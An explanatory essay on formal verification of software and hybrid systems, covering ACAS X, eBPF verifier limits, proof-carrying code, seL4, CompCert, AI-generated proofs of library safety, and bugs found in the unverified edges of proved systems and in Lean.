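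A property can persist even when a simple sign argument fails to prove it. If a tank drains at a rate equal to its level x, so that x′ = −x, the level is always falling but never reaches 0. To prove this, one can add a second quantity y with y′ = y/2. The product xy² changes at the rate −xy² + xy², which is 0. If y starts at the value that makes the product 1, the product stays at 1, so x can never reach 0. Platzer calls y a *differential ghost*.

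In *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018), Platzer and Yong Kiam Tan proved that a few such rules are enough to decide whether a proposed property is invariant for any polynomial differential equations, if the property can be stated in Tarski's arithmetic. So a machine can check an invariant, but somebody still has to propose it. Some safe hybrid systems have no invariant of this kind, for the same reason that no tool can be both sound and complete for program safety.

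### Sixteen kinds of advice to a pilot

The largest test of these methods has been ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for airliners that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace an older one. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend, or stop doing either. It chooses among 16 advisories using a large table of scores that an optimisation program computed in advance. The aim is to keep the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time.

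Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found the table too large to verify directly as a hybrid system. They instead worked out a safe region for each advisory, a set of positions and speeds from which the two aircraft never get too close if the pilot follows the advice. They proved these regions safe in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and left quantities such as the pilot's delay as symbols, so the theorem covers every value. A program then compared the table with these regions.

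The natural definition of the safe regions begins "for every time t", but a fast check needs a formula without quantifiers. Tarski's procedure can produce one in principle, but in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues judged that existing programs would not finish in a reasonable time. So they built the formula by hand from the geometry and proved that it was equivalent to the original definition.

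The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 points of the table. For a pilot who took three seconds to react, 15,160,434,734 of them, or 2.3 per cent, were counterexamples, where the table's advice fell outside the safe region although some other advice would have been inside it.

In one counterexample, where the pilot reacts at once, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. Another aircraft, 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot acted, the two would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. Instead, the pilot follows the table's instruction to stop climbing and levels off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft pass 67 feet apart vertically. A major cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, which the developers set about improving.

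Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were less alarming because the theorem assumed that the pilot would follow one piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X can correct itself a moment later. In the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a theorem about advice that is safe as long as a suitable correction can follow. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. The check took about eight days on ten 48-core machines.

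Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification, because they checked only the points and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Their theorem also assumes that the system knows both aircraft's exact positions and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Rachel Cleaveland, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer dropped the straight-line assumption in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), which treats the encounter as a game against an aircraft that can manoeuvre.

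### Newer work

Changing a design normally means proving its safety again. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) developed a way to carry the old proof over, with ACAS X as one of their case studies. If the old system is an over-approximation of the new one, its safety proof still applies, and only the changed part needs a new argument. They give an example in which an engineer adds a seemingly harmless instruction that checks whether an otherwise unused variable is 0 and then sets it to 1. Inside a loop, the check fails on the second pass, and the system stops.

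Like Lean, KeYmaera X relies on a small kernel, but its users often turn to outside software such as Wolfram Engine for questions of real arithmetic.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies KeYmaera X to Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles. It models a vehicle following a series of waypoints, states safety properties and properties that the vehicle eventually gets somewhere, and adds a runtime monitor. This partly answers Dickson's question of why nobody has a safety proof for a self-driving car, since it covers the component that follows a given path but not the ones that perceive the road.

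Language models may help propose invariants, a step that no procedure can always do. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses them with KeYmaera X. In one log, the system has a temperature limit, and the proposed invariant combines the temperature with the amounts of two other quantities. KeYmaera X confirmed in 16 milliseconds that the invariant holds at the start.

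## How can a system be designed so that it can be checked?

No procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but deciding which programs may run doesn't require that. Whoever decides can reject some safe programs, as long as they reject every unsafe one and accept all the programs they promised to accept. Whether a machine can make these decisions depends on which programs the promise covers.

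### What a gatekeeper needs

Pérez-Acle gives the exact condition. Let P be the set of programs that meet the specification, O the set of programs that the gatekeeper must admit, and A the set that it does admit. Everything in O meets the specification. The gatekeeper keeps its promise and lets in nothing forbidden when

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

which means that A contains all of O and nothing outside P. A program that is in P but not in O can go either way.

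By the *admission theorem*, a gatekeeper that always answers exists exactly when some decidable set A satisfies this condition. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, A need only have a procedure that eventually accepts every member and never accepts anything else. The first claim holds because a gatekeeper that always answers is a decision procedure for the set it admits, and conversely, a decision procedure for a suitable A gives a gatekeeper that admits the programs it accepts and refuses the rest. The same argument covers gatekeepers that may never answer.

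The theorem builds on *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006), which considers a gatekeeper that must admit every program meeting the specification, so that O and P are the same set. If the gatekeeper must decide before the program runs, it can enforce exactly the decidable requirements. These include "stops within 100 steps" but not "stops eventually". A program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, so the gatekeeper can check the first requirement by trying the finitely many inputs of that length.

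Suppose people submit designs for water tanks, and each design consists of three whole numbers: the highest permitted level C, the switching point k, and the largest rise d in one step. Every design uses the familiar controller, which runs the pump when the level one step earlier was at most k. The highest level such a tank can reach is k + 2d, so the gatekeeper can admit a design exactly when k + 2d ≤ C. It admits the original tank, since 90 + 6 ≤ 100. It refuses every tank with an extra computer wired to the pump, including the safe ones, because three numbers can't describe such a tank.

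If the gatekeeper had to admit every safe tank, with or without an extra computer, no program could do the job. Making some requests optional isn't enough to make it possible. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, any program can arrive marked as mandatory or as optional, and the gatekeeper has to admit a safe program only if it is marked as mandatory. No suitable set A exists, because sorting the mandatory requests into safe and unsafe is as hard as sorting all programs.

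The promise must therefore be limited to programs of some recognisable form. The design claim applies to an organisation that can make its suppliers, human or AI, write in that form.

### Proving the tank safe

The gatekeeper's rule for tanks relies on the claim that the level never exceeds k + 2d, which is 96 for the original tank. Proving this for runs of any length requires an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

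A state is a pair (x, y), where x is the current level and y is the previous level. Both are 0 at the start. The pump is on if y is at most 90. Each step replaces (x, y) with (x′, x), where x′ is the new level.

The requirement that x is at most 100 can't serve as the invariant by itself, because it holds at the start but not every step preserves it. If the current level is 100 and the previous level was 90, the pump is on, and the next level can be 103. The tank never goes from 90 to 100 in one step, because the level can't rise by 10 litres that quickly, but "x is at most 100" doesn't exclude that case.

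A stronger property does: **x is at most 96, and x is at most y + 3.** It holds at the start, and there are two cases to check for a step:

- If the pump is on, y is at most 90, so x is at most 93 and x′ is at most 96. The level rises by at most 3, so x′ is also at most x + 3.
- If the pump is off, x′ is at most x. So x′ is at most 96, and it is certainly at most x + 3.

In both cases the property holds for the new pair (x′, x). So the level is at most 96 at every step, and the requirement follows.

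This invariant also allows some states that the tank can't reach, such as a level of 5 litres straight after a level of 50. That does no harm, because the invariant excludes every bad state and no step leads from an allowed state to an excluded one. In the Lean definition `Safe`, states record the pump setting instead of the previous level, so the corresponding invariant is that the level is at most 96, and at most 93 if the pump is on.

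Somebody has to think of the extra clause, but for this tank a machine could find it. It would start from "at most 100" and look for permitted states from which one step can take the level above 100. It would find the states with the pump on and more than 97 litres in the tank, exclude them, and then look for permitted states that lead to an excluded one. There are none, because the pump is on only if the level one step earlier was at most 90, which makes the level now at most 93. So "at most 100, and at most 97 if the pump is on" is also an invariant.

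For programs in general, such a search may never end. In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, Bugrara (2019) attributes much of the difficulty of using verification tools to this problem. Provers require a person to supply an invariant for every loop whose length isn't fixed in advance, and non-experts find these invariants hard to write.

### Programs that always finish

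The proof assumes that the controller makes a decision at every step. A controller that got stuck in a calculation could leave the pump running. One remedy is to write the controller in a language in which every program finishes.

Lean is such a language by default. When someone defines a recursive function, Lean first checks whether each recursive call works on a smaller part of some input, as when a function of n calls itself on n − 1. If that fails, it searches for a quantity that decreases with every call. The programmer can name this quantity, or give up the guarantee of termination by marking the function `partial` or `unsafe`.

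A quantity like this is called a *ranking function*. It assigns a whole number to each state, and the number gets smaller at every step, so the program can't run forever. Turing used the idea in 1949. Some loops need more than a single number:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if someone presses the button:
        x = x - 1
        y = whatever number they type
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

The loop always ends, but its starting state doesn't set a limit on how long it runs, because the person may type any number. The traditional solution orders pairs (x, y) like words in a dictionary, by x first and then by y. Pairs of whole numbers can't decrease forever in this order.

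Finding a single such order for a large program is difficult. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) describes a method based on Ramsey's theorem that uses several simple quantities instead. For any two moments in the run, at least one quantity must be lower at the later moment than at the earlier one. In the example, x is lower if someone pressed the button in between, and otherwise y is.

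To see why this is enough, suppose the loop ran forever, and label each pair of moments with a quantity that decreased between them. By Ramsey's theorem, there is an infinite set of moments in which every pair has the same label. The quantity with that label would then decrease forever, which is impossible. Comparing only neighbouring moments would not be enough, because a loop that alternates between raising x while lowering y and lowering x while raising y passes that test and can run forever.

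An engineer can prove the parts of a program separately with this method, which makes it practical for large programs. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* presents an earlier tool by the same three researchers, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, who tried it on device drivers. It could handle program fragments of more than 20,000 lines. For loops whose conditions and updates are all linear inequalities, a computer can find a linear ranking function in polynomial time if there is one. Ben-Amram writes in *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* that several researchers discovered this independently by turning the search into a linear programming problem. When a tool finds no ranking function, it returns "unknown".

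Languages of this kind always exclude some programs that finish. The argument is in *on termination*, a message to a mailing list for the programming language Haskell. Suppose the language's programs are numbered and one of them is an interpreter e, so that e(n, x) is the result of running program n on input x. Then the language also contains the program d(x) = e(x, x) + 1. If d is program number m, then d(m) = e(m, m) + 1 = d(m) + 1, which is impossible. So the language can't contain its own interpreter, even though that interpreter always finishes.

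McBride's *Turing-Completeness Totally Free* shows that, even with this exclusion, such a language can describe programs that may never finish, using a description that leaves open how to carry out their recursive calls. One could then run the description for a limited number of steps.

A pump controller should run indefinitely, but each of its decisions has to finish. Turner, in *Total Functional Programming*, allows for this by giving finite data a different type from data that may go on forever, such as a stream of sensor readings.

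### The verifier in the Linux kernel

Programmers can also use an ordinary programming language and have a checker reject programs it can't analyze. The most widely used example is the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier. It checks programs that filter network traffic or record what the machine is doing. These programs run inside the kernel at full speed with few runtime checks, so a mistake in one could crash the computer.

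The eBPF verifier goes through a program one instruction at a time and tracks the range of possible values for each register, according to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*. At a branch, it follows both paths. If a register holds a value from 10 to 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier uses 21 to 30 on one path and 10 to 20 on the other. It rejects the program if any path could read memory it shouldn't, fail to release a lock, or run forever.

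Until version 5.3 of the kernel, the verifier rejected every program with a loop. It now accepts loops that repeat a limited number of times, but it checks every repetition, so a loop of 20 instructions that runs 100 times counts as at least 2,000 instructions. The verifier stops after a million instructions.

Ranges are quick to calculate, but they lose the relations between values. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up s bytes, where s is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte s and takes up at most 800 − s bytes, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier has separate ranges for s and 800 − s, each from 0 to 800. It adds them, gets a possible end at byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

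The tank has the same problem if the controller stores the current and previous levels and a checker keeps one range for each. The range for the previous level always includes values up to 90, so the checker has to allow for the pump being on at any current level, and the upper limit for the current level rises by 3 at every step without end. A controller that stores the pump setting instead behaves identically. If the checker treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, the ranges for this controller settle at 0–93 with the pump on and 89–96 with it off, and the tank passes.

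Programmers often do this sort of rewriting for the eBPF verifier. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, collected 72 changes that developers of three well-known eBPF projects made because the verifier rejected safe programs. In 27 cases the developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. In 22 they changed the source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could handle. Another project needed seven programs for a job that should have taken two.

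These were all wrong rejections because Jia and colleagues had looked only for those. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, started with reports of any kind of rejection and reproduced 235. In 191, the program had a bug. In the other 44 (19 per cent), the source code was correct, and the fix was in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). People are more likely to report a rejection that puzzles them, so the share of wrong rejections among all rejections may be lower. Neither study shows how many safe programs the verifier rejects.

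*BeePL* (2025) notes that the verifier has accepted unsafe programs as well as rejected safe ones, and that nobody had formally specified what it should guarantee.

### Proofs that come with the program

In the buffer example, the programmer knows a simple reason the program is safe, but the verifier cannot use it. Proof-carrying code lets the programmer supply that reason.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried this with small programs that filter network packets. The kernel publishes a safety policy and checks each program's proof against the code it has received, so it doesn't matter whether someone altered the program on the way. Checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds per program. The filters then ran with no further checks, and faster than filters made with the other safe methods of the time. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

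That difficulty lasted for a long time. In 2019 Bugrara wrote that researchers had studied proof-carrying code extensively but nobody used it in practice. In November 2025 Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed adding a form of it to the Linux kernel. The ordinary verifier runs first. If one of its checks fails, it produces a formula stating that the program reaches this point and breaks the rule. For the buffer, leaving out some conversions between number formats, the formula is

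0 ≤ s ≤ 800 and s + (800 − s) > 800

A solver outside the kernel then looks for a proof that the formula is contradictory, and a checker inside the kernel checks that proof. The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes 852 bytes. Its central step cancels s, which leaves 800 > 800.

With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The largest proof was 8.4 megabytes long, and the kernel checked it in about three seconds. The kernel relies on the correctness of the proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code, but not on that of the solver, which has more than 500,000.

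Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the five-thousand-line checker when they tried to describe it formally. Some of its algebraic rules were false, and for some proof steps it accepted the stated conclusion without checking anything. The team showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program into the kernel. This counts against the idea that a checker is trustworthy because people can read it.

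Cai and colleagues replaced the checker with a new one, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts a proof only if the formula is contradictory. They also proved that it always releases the memory it uses and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of its input. In their tests, Keel accepted every valid proof that the old checker accepted and 16 more, rejected the forged proofs, and took less time overall. Users still have to trust the C compiler, the part of the verifier that produces the formula, and a few smaller components.

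The best form for such proofs isn't settled. An abstract for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) compares three existing designs and proposes a more limited proof language made specifically for eBPF.

### Time limits and contracts

A system can also use a timer to guarantee that programs end. Jia and colleagues built Rex, an alternative to the eBPF verifier, in which people write kernel programs in the safe part of the programming language Rust. The Rust compiler rules out most memory errors, and a timer stops any program that runs too long and releases the resources it was holding.

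A time limit doesn't reject any program in advance, but it can interrupt a correct program that is slow. The designer has to decide what happens then. In the tank example, the pump should switch off. Rex also requires users to trust the Rust compiler, and Rex's safety measures are meant to catch programmers' mistakes, not to stop attackers.

For large systems, the most useful technique is to prove the parts separately. Each part gets a *contract*, which states what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The tank has three parts:

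- The sensor reports the level one step earlier.
- The controller runs the pump only if the reading is at most 90.
- The pump raises the level by at most 3 litres a step when it is on and never raises it when it is off.

The proof of the invariant uses only these three statements. The controller's contract doesn't require it to run the pump at low levels, so an engineer could install one that waits for cheap electricity, and the level would still never exceed 96. The engineer would only have to prove that the new controller meets its contract. The proofs of seL4 and of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, are also built in layers connected by statements of this kind.

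The eBPF verifier has offered a simple form of this since Linux 5.6. It normally rechecks a function at every call. If the programmer declares the function as global, the verifier checks it once, on its own, with no assumptions about the values it will receive. This is much faster, but the verifier rejects more programs. For example, a function that reads entry i of a ten-entry table is safe if every caller passes a valid i, but the verifier rejects it as a global function unless the function itself checks that i is in range.

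The assumptions in a contract can also leave out cases that matter. When Bugrara verified a small Ethereum program, it wasn't clear how long an input the program could handle, so Bugrara assumed inputs of at most 2^16 bytes. The proof doesn't apply to longer inputs.

### Monitors with a simple backup

Many requirements that nobody can check in advance are easy to enforce while the program runs. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a program that must never write to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No procedure can decide for every program whether it obeys this rule, but a *monitor* can check each write before it happens and block the forbidden ones, provided it can look at least one step ahead.

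Monitors slow programs down. They also detect a problem only when it is about to happen, so the system may have to undo half-finished work. There are also requirements that no monitor can enforce. For example, a program may be required to behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist, but a monitor can't compare the run it is watching with a run that never took place. Hamlen and colleagues suggest changing the program so that every directory listing it receives leaves out the secret file. This enforces the requirement without determining whether the original program would have violated it.

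Blocking an action doesn't always keep a physical system safe, because the water or aircraft it controls keeps moving. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design for such systems, the *black-box simplex architecture*. An advanced controller of any kind proposes actions. Before each one, the monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If not, the backup takes over.

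The backup for the tank switches the pump off. If the latest reading, which is one step old, is y, then the level is now at most y + 3, and one more step with the pump on brings it to at most y + 6. The monitor can therefore let the pump run whenever y is at most 94, since the level will then be at most 100 when the backup takes over. The earlier proof works again, with 100 in place of 96 and 94 in place of 90. The proof doesn't depend on how the advanced controller chooses its actions, so that controller could be a large neural network that nobody understands.

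The monitor only has to look a couple of steps ahead, so the check is much easier than a proof about everything the advanced controller might ever do. The ACAS X theorem in which a later correction can repair earlier advice uses a similar idea.

The method needs a backup that works from every state the monitor allows, and some systems don't have one. A controller can stop filling a tank at any time, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and nobody can recall a message after sending it. According to the response to critiques, it is also an open question how far ahead people can verify that a system will remain recoverable.

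### How much a cautious check rejects

Pérez-Acle's experiments with small finite models give some idea of how many safe systems a simple rule rejects. Of the 2,744 models with three states, 1,850 are safe. The rule "no forbidden operation anywhere in the model" accepted about 1,330 of the safe models, or 71.9 per cent. With five states, it accepted 47.3 per cent of the safe models.

The corresponding rule for confidentiality was "publishes nothing at all", and its share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. A simple test for loops in the model made no mistakes on the requirement that the system answer every input.

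Undecidability doesn't explain these losses, because a computer can classify every finite model exactly. Every safe model that the first rule rejected had a forbidden operation in a state its run never enters. Larger models can have more such states, which helps explain why the share fell. A check that follows only the run from the initial state would admit all the safe models, and it would take at most five steps for a model with five states.

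Checking every state of a larger system may be too slow, but there are many options between that and a list of forbidden instructions. A checker can track ranges of values or relations between values, or it can accept a proof for the cases where its own method fails, as Sun's addition to the eBPF verifier does. Each of these accepts more safe programs than the list does, but takes more time to run or more work to build.

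If programs can use unlimited memory, every sound checker rejects infinitely many safe ones. This matters a lot to someone who has to judge other people's programs, but an engineer designing a tank needs only one safe controller that the checker accepts. The engineer can often get one by rewriting a rejected controller, for example to store the pump setting instead of the previous level.

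## What have verified systems cost, and where have they failed?

It takes a few minutes to rewrite the tank's controller so that a checker accepts it. A team in Australia spent several years doing the same kind of work on the kernel of an operating system, the part that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart.

### The seL4 kernel

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. This rules out crashes and operations that finish normally but do the wrong thing.

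Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof has about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and took about 20 person-years. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and eleven into the seL4 proof itself, or three to four lines of C per person per working day. Klein and colleagues thought they could prove a second kernel of this kind in 6 person-years. For comparison, they cited an industry rule of thumb that a high level of conventional security certification costs $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for a kernel of this size.

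The seL4 team chose much of the design to make the proof possible. In an ordinary kernel, a device can interrupt the code at almost any instruction, so a proof has to account for what might have changed in between. seL4 keeps interrupts switched off and checks for them only at a few points, and the version in the proof ran on a single processor core. Each operation checks all its conditions before it changes anything, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation. Programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory, so the proof only has to show that the kernel keeps the allocated regions apart. Most device drivers are outside the kernel too. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including `goto` and calls through function pointers. Despite these restrictions, seL4 was about as fast as other high-performance kernels in its family.

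Testing had found 16 bugs in the C code. The proof found another 144, mostly slips such as missing checks on user input. An earlier stage of the proof compared a detailed design with the abstract specification and led to about 500 changes across both. Roughly half of those changes fixed mistakes in the design.

The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel and the hardware all worked correctly. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the machine code it produced for seL4 matched the C code. The theorem still did not cover timing, so seL4 could satisfy the theorem and still leak a secret through how long an operation takes.

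A proof published in September 2026 suggests that the restrictions on interrupts and processor cores are no longer necessary, at least for small kernels. It covers the compiled binary of xv6, a teaching operating system, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The theorem allows for eight cores, interrupts at any point, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures.

Around 2015, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA also invited hackers to break into a helicopter's flight-control computer, whose software DARPA's researchers had built with formal methods. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that experienced hackers with direct, privileged access to software almost always find a way in, but these failed despite repeated attempts. DARPA's programme also used seL4. The hackers' failure is only a test result, but it concerns the real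 machine, which the theorems don't.

### The CompCert compiler

Most proofs about source code apply to the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, in Rocq, that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) reports that the work took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, of which 14 per cent were the compiler's algorithms and 76 per cent the proof, so the proof is between five and six times as long as the compiler. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, gives a ratio of eight. Both ratios are well below seL4's 23. CompCert's may be lower because Leroy wrote the compiler in Rocq's own language, which has no pointers or changing memory to reason about.

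Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs whose meaning the C standard fixes completely. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

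CompCert's early wrong-code errors came from its front end, which reads the C source and which Leroy had not yet verified. The formal description of the PowerPC processor also omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions that don't exist for programs with very large stack frames. The assembler rejected them.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle of the CompCert compiler, where all the other compilers they tested had bugs. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This is unusually good evidence that verification works, because the same test found hundreds of errors in compilers without proofs.

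### What AI has changed

Few projects could afford to pay experts to write 23 lines of proof for each line of code. In *Prediction* (late 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to change the economics of verification completely. Kleppmann thought writing proofs was one of the best uses for language models, because a checker rejects their mistakes and makes them try again, so nonsense wastes time but does no harm.

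When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that the agent could complete many complex proof steps by itself but still needed an expert as "project manager". Later models needed less help. Claude Opus 4.7 took 30 minutes to write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design, in 1,859 lines of verified Rocq. People supplied the requirements and settings but did not intervene after that. A test of the interpreter with 98.2 million inputs then found no crashes.

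*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a far larger project, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software with unusual inputs. OSS-Fuzz has short programs for each library, called fuzz tests, that take a string of bytes, pass it to the library, and fail if something goes wrong.

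A fuzz test defines what counts as failure, so it can serve as a specification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 fuzz tests would pass on any input under 64 megabytes, meaning the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. That limit allows more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, too many to run. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

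*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs come to about 180 million lines. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, three times the length of the whole seL4 proof. The proofs are long partly because they are about machine code, which takes many instructions to do what one line of C does. But when only a machine will read a proof, its length matters mostly because longer proofs take more computing.

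The theorems are much weaker than seL4's. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy "exits normally". It would therefore be misleading to compare a few weeks of work directly with seL4's 20 person-years. Still, memory errors are among the bugs that attackers exploit most, so ruling them out is very valuable even if the library has other faults.

Some of the libraries did not pass their tests on every input, so no proof was possible until someone changed the code. Claude patched these and then proved the patched versions. According to RBC-Ukraine, Claude found hundreds of hidden errors, which suggests that patching was common, though a few libraries may account for many of them. The errors included:

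- a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory;
- a mistake in an image decoder that showed up only with an input of nearly 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory;
- a read outside the permitted range that depended on the order of operations on open files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used parser for XML files.

Most fuzz tests would never reach the image decoder's mistake, because they mainly try small inputs. For each patched library, the theorem covers only the new version, so people who keep using the old one get no guarantee.

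The results are evidence against the strong claim that only systems built for checking can be checked. Nobody designed these libraries for proof, and some were proved safe without any change to their code. But the results don't show what share of existing software would pass. The 123 libraries are the successes, and Anthropic also published specifications for targets it could not prove. All 123 already had fuzz tests, too, and a library tested heavily for years is probably easier to prove safe than one nobody has examined.

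### The computers people use

Anthropic's theorems cover single-threaded RISC-V programs that contain all the library code they need and run on a model of Linux with a fixed memory budget. Anthropic acknowledged that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them at run time to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, rather than to musl, the smaller C library Anthropic used.

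*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder verification is in the usual setting. Before a program begins its own work, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function used during this start-up has 14 instructions in musl, 4 of them branches. The glibc version chosen for the processor in question has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because programmers have tuned it for speed.

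Two security companies, Zellic and V12, started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a Lean proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux loads it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. It shows that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, but it doesn't rule out a run getting stuck or crashing during glibc's start-up. It also assumes one particular processor, a kernel that never refuses requests for memory, and no interference from outside. As with xv6, one reason for working on binaries is that people then don't have to trust a compiler.

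Proofs also need maintenance. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Ochem, an executive at the verification company AdaCore, describes returning to code after proving it correct seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the newest version of the proof tool used different search methods and could no longer find the proof. Ochem kept postponing the repair, which would have taken several days of routine work, and finally gave it to an AI agent. This problem mainly affects tools that search for a proof on every run. A kernel that checks a stored proof doesn't need to search, but changes to the proof assistant or its libraries can still break the scripts that generate the proof.

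AI has helped less with specifications. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone still has to write a specification before an AI system can prove anything about an application. The fuzz tests avoided this problem only because the same specification, "doesn't crash", applies to every library.

### Failures around the proved code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers read and tested the code, looking for bugs at the edges of each system, where they should remain if a proof covers the middle. Some of the bugs crashed servers, and some gave clients wrong results.

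Eleven of the bugs were in the *shim*, the thin layer of unverified code that connects a proved program to the network and the disk. In one, a server that crashed while saving a snapshot of its state could lose data because the shim replaced the old copy unsafely. The proof had assumed that saved data would not be lost. Three more bugs were in specifications and two in the verification tools. None was in the distributed protocols, the rules by which the computers agree. These are notoriously hard to get right, and the proofs covered them.

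Most of the mistakes were in the small part of the unverified code that touches the verified part, which made them easier to find. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for that part, and it automatically detected 13 of the 16 mistakes. An engineer with a proof therefore still has to test, but can concentrate on the proof's assumptions. For the tank, those are the assumptions about the sensor and the pump's wiring.

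The same pattern appeared in 2026 in a compression library written and proved correct in Lean. Using automated testing, a researcher found two bugs, neither in the code that the proofs covered. One was in a part of the library that had no specification, and it let an attacker stop the program from working. The other made the program write beyond the memory it had reserved. This second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for jobs such as allocating memory. It could have caused users of the library to lose data, and it could also affect Lean programs unrelated to compression.

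A mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code can also produce a false theorem. For long calculations, Lean lets users run compiled code and accept the answer as proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a string. When the requested part started at an enormous position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could then prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

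The security firm found this with GPT-5.6 and reported it to Lean's developers, who merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours later and removed the remaining mismatch after five days. The kernel was not at fault. A theorem that relies on the shortcut depends on an extra axiom, and Lean lists a theorem's axioms on request, so a careful reader could have spotted this one.

### False theorems in Lean's kernel

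The kernel itself had worse problems in July and August 2026. A kernel error can let the checker accept a false statement as an ordinary theorem without leaving an extra axiom behind.

The July release notes of Lean (2026) describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and the developers fixed on 22 July. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean checks it, and the bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. The bug added little danger because such programs could already cheat in cruder ways. For proofs from untrusted people, the developers recommend a tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect.

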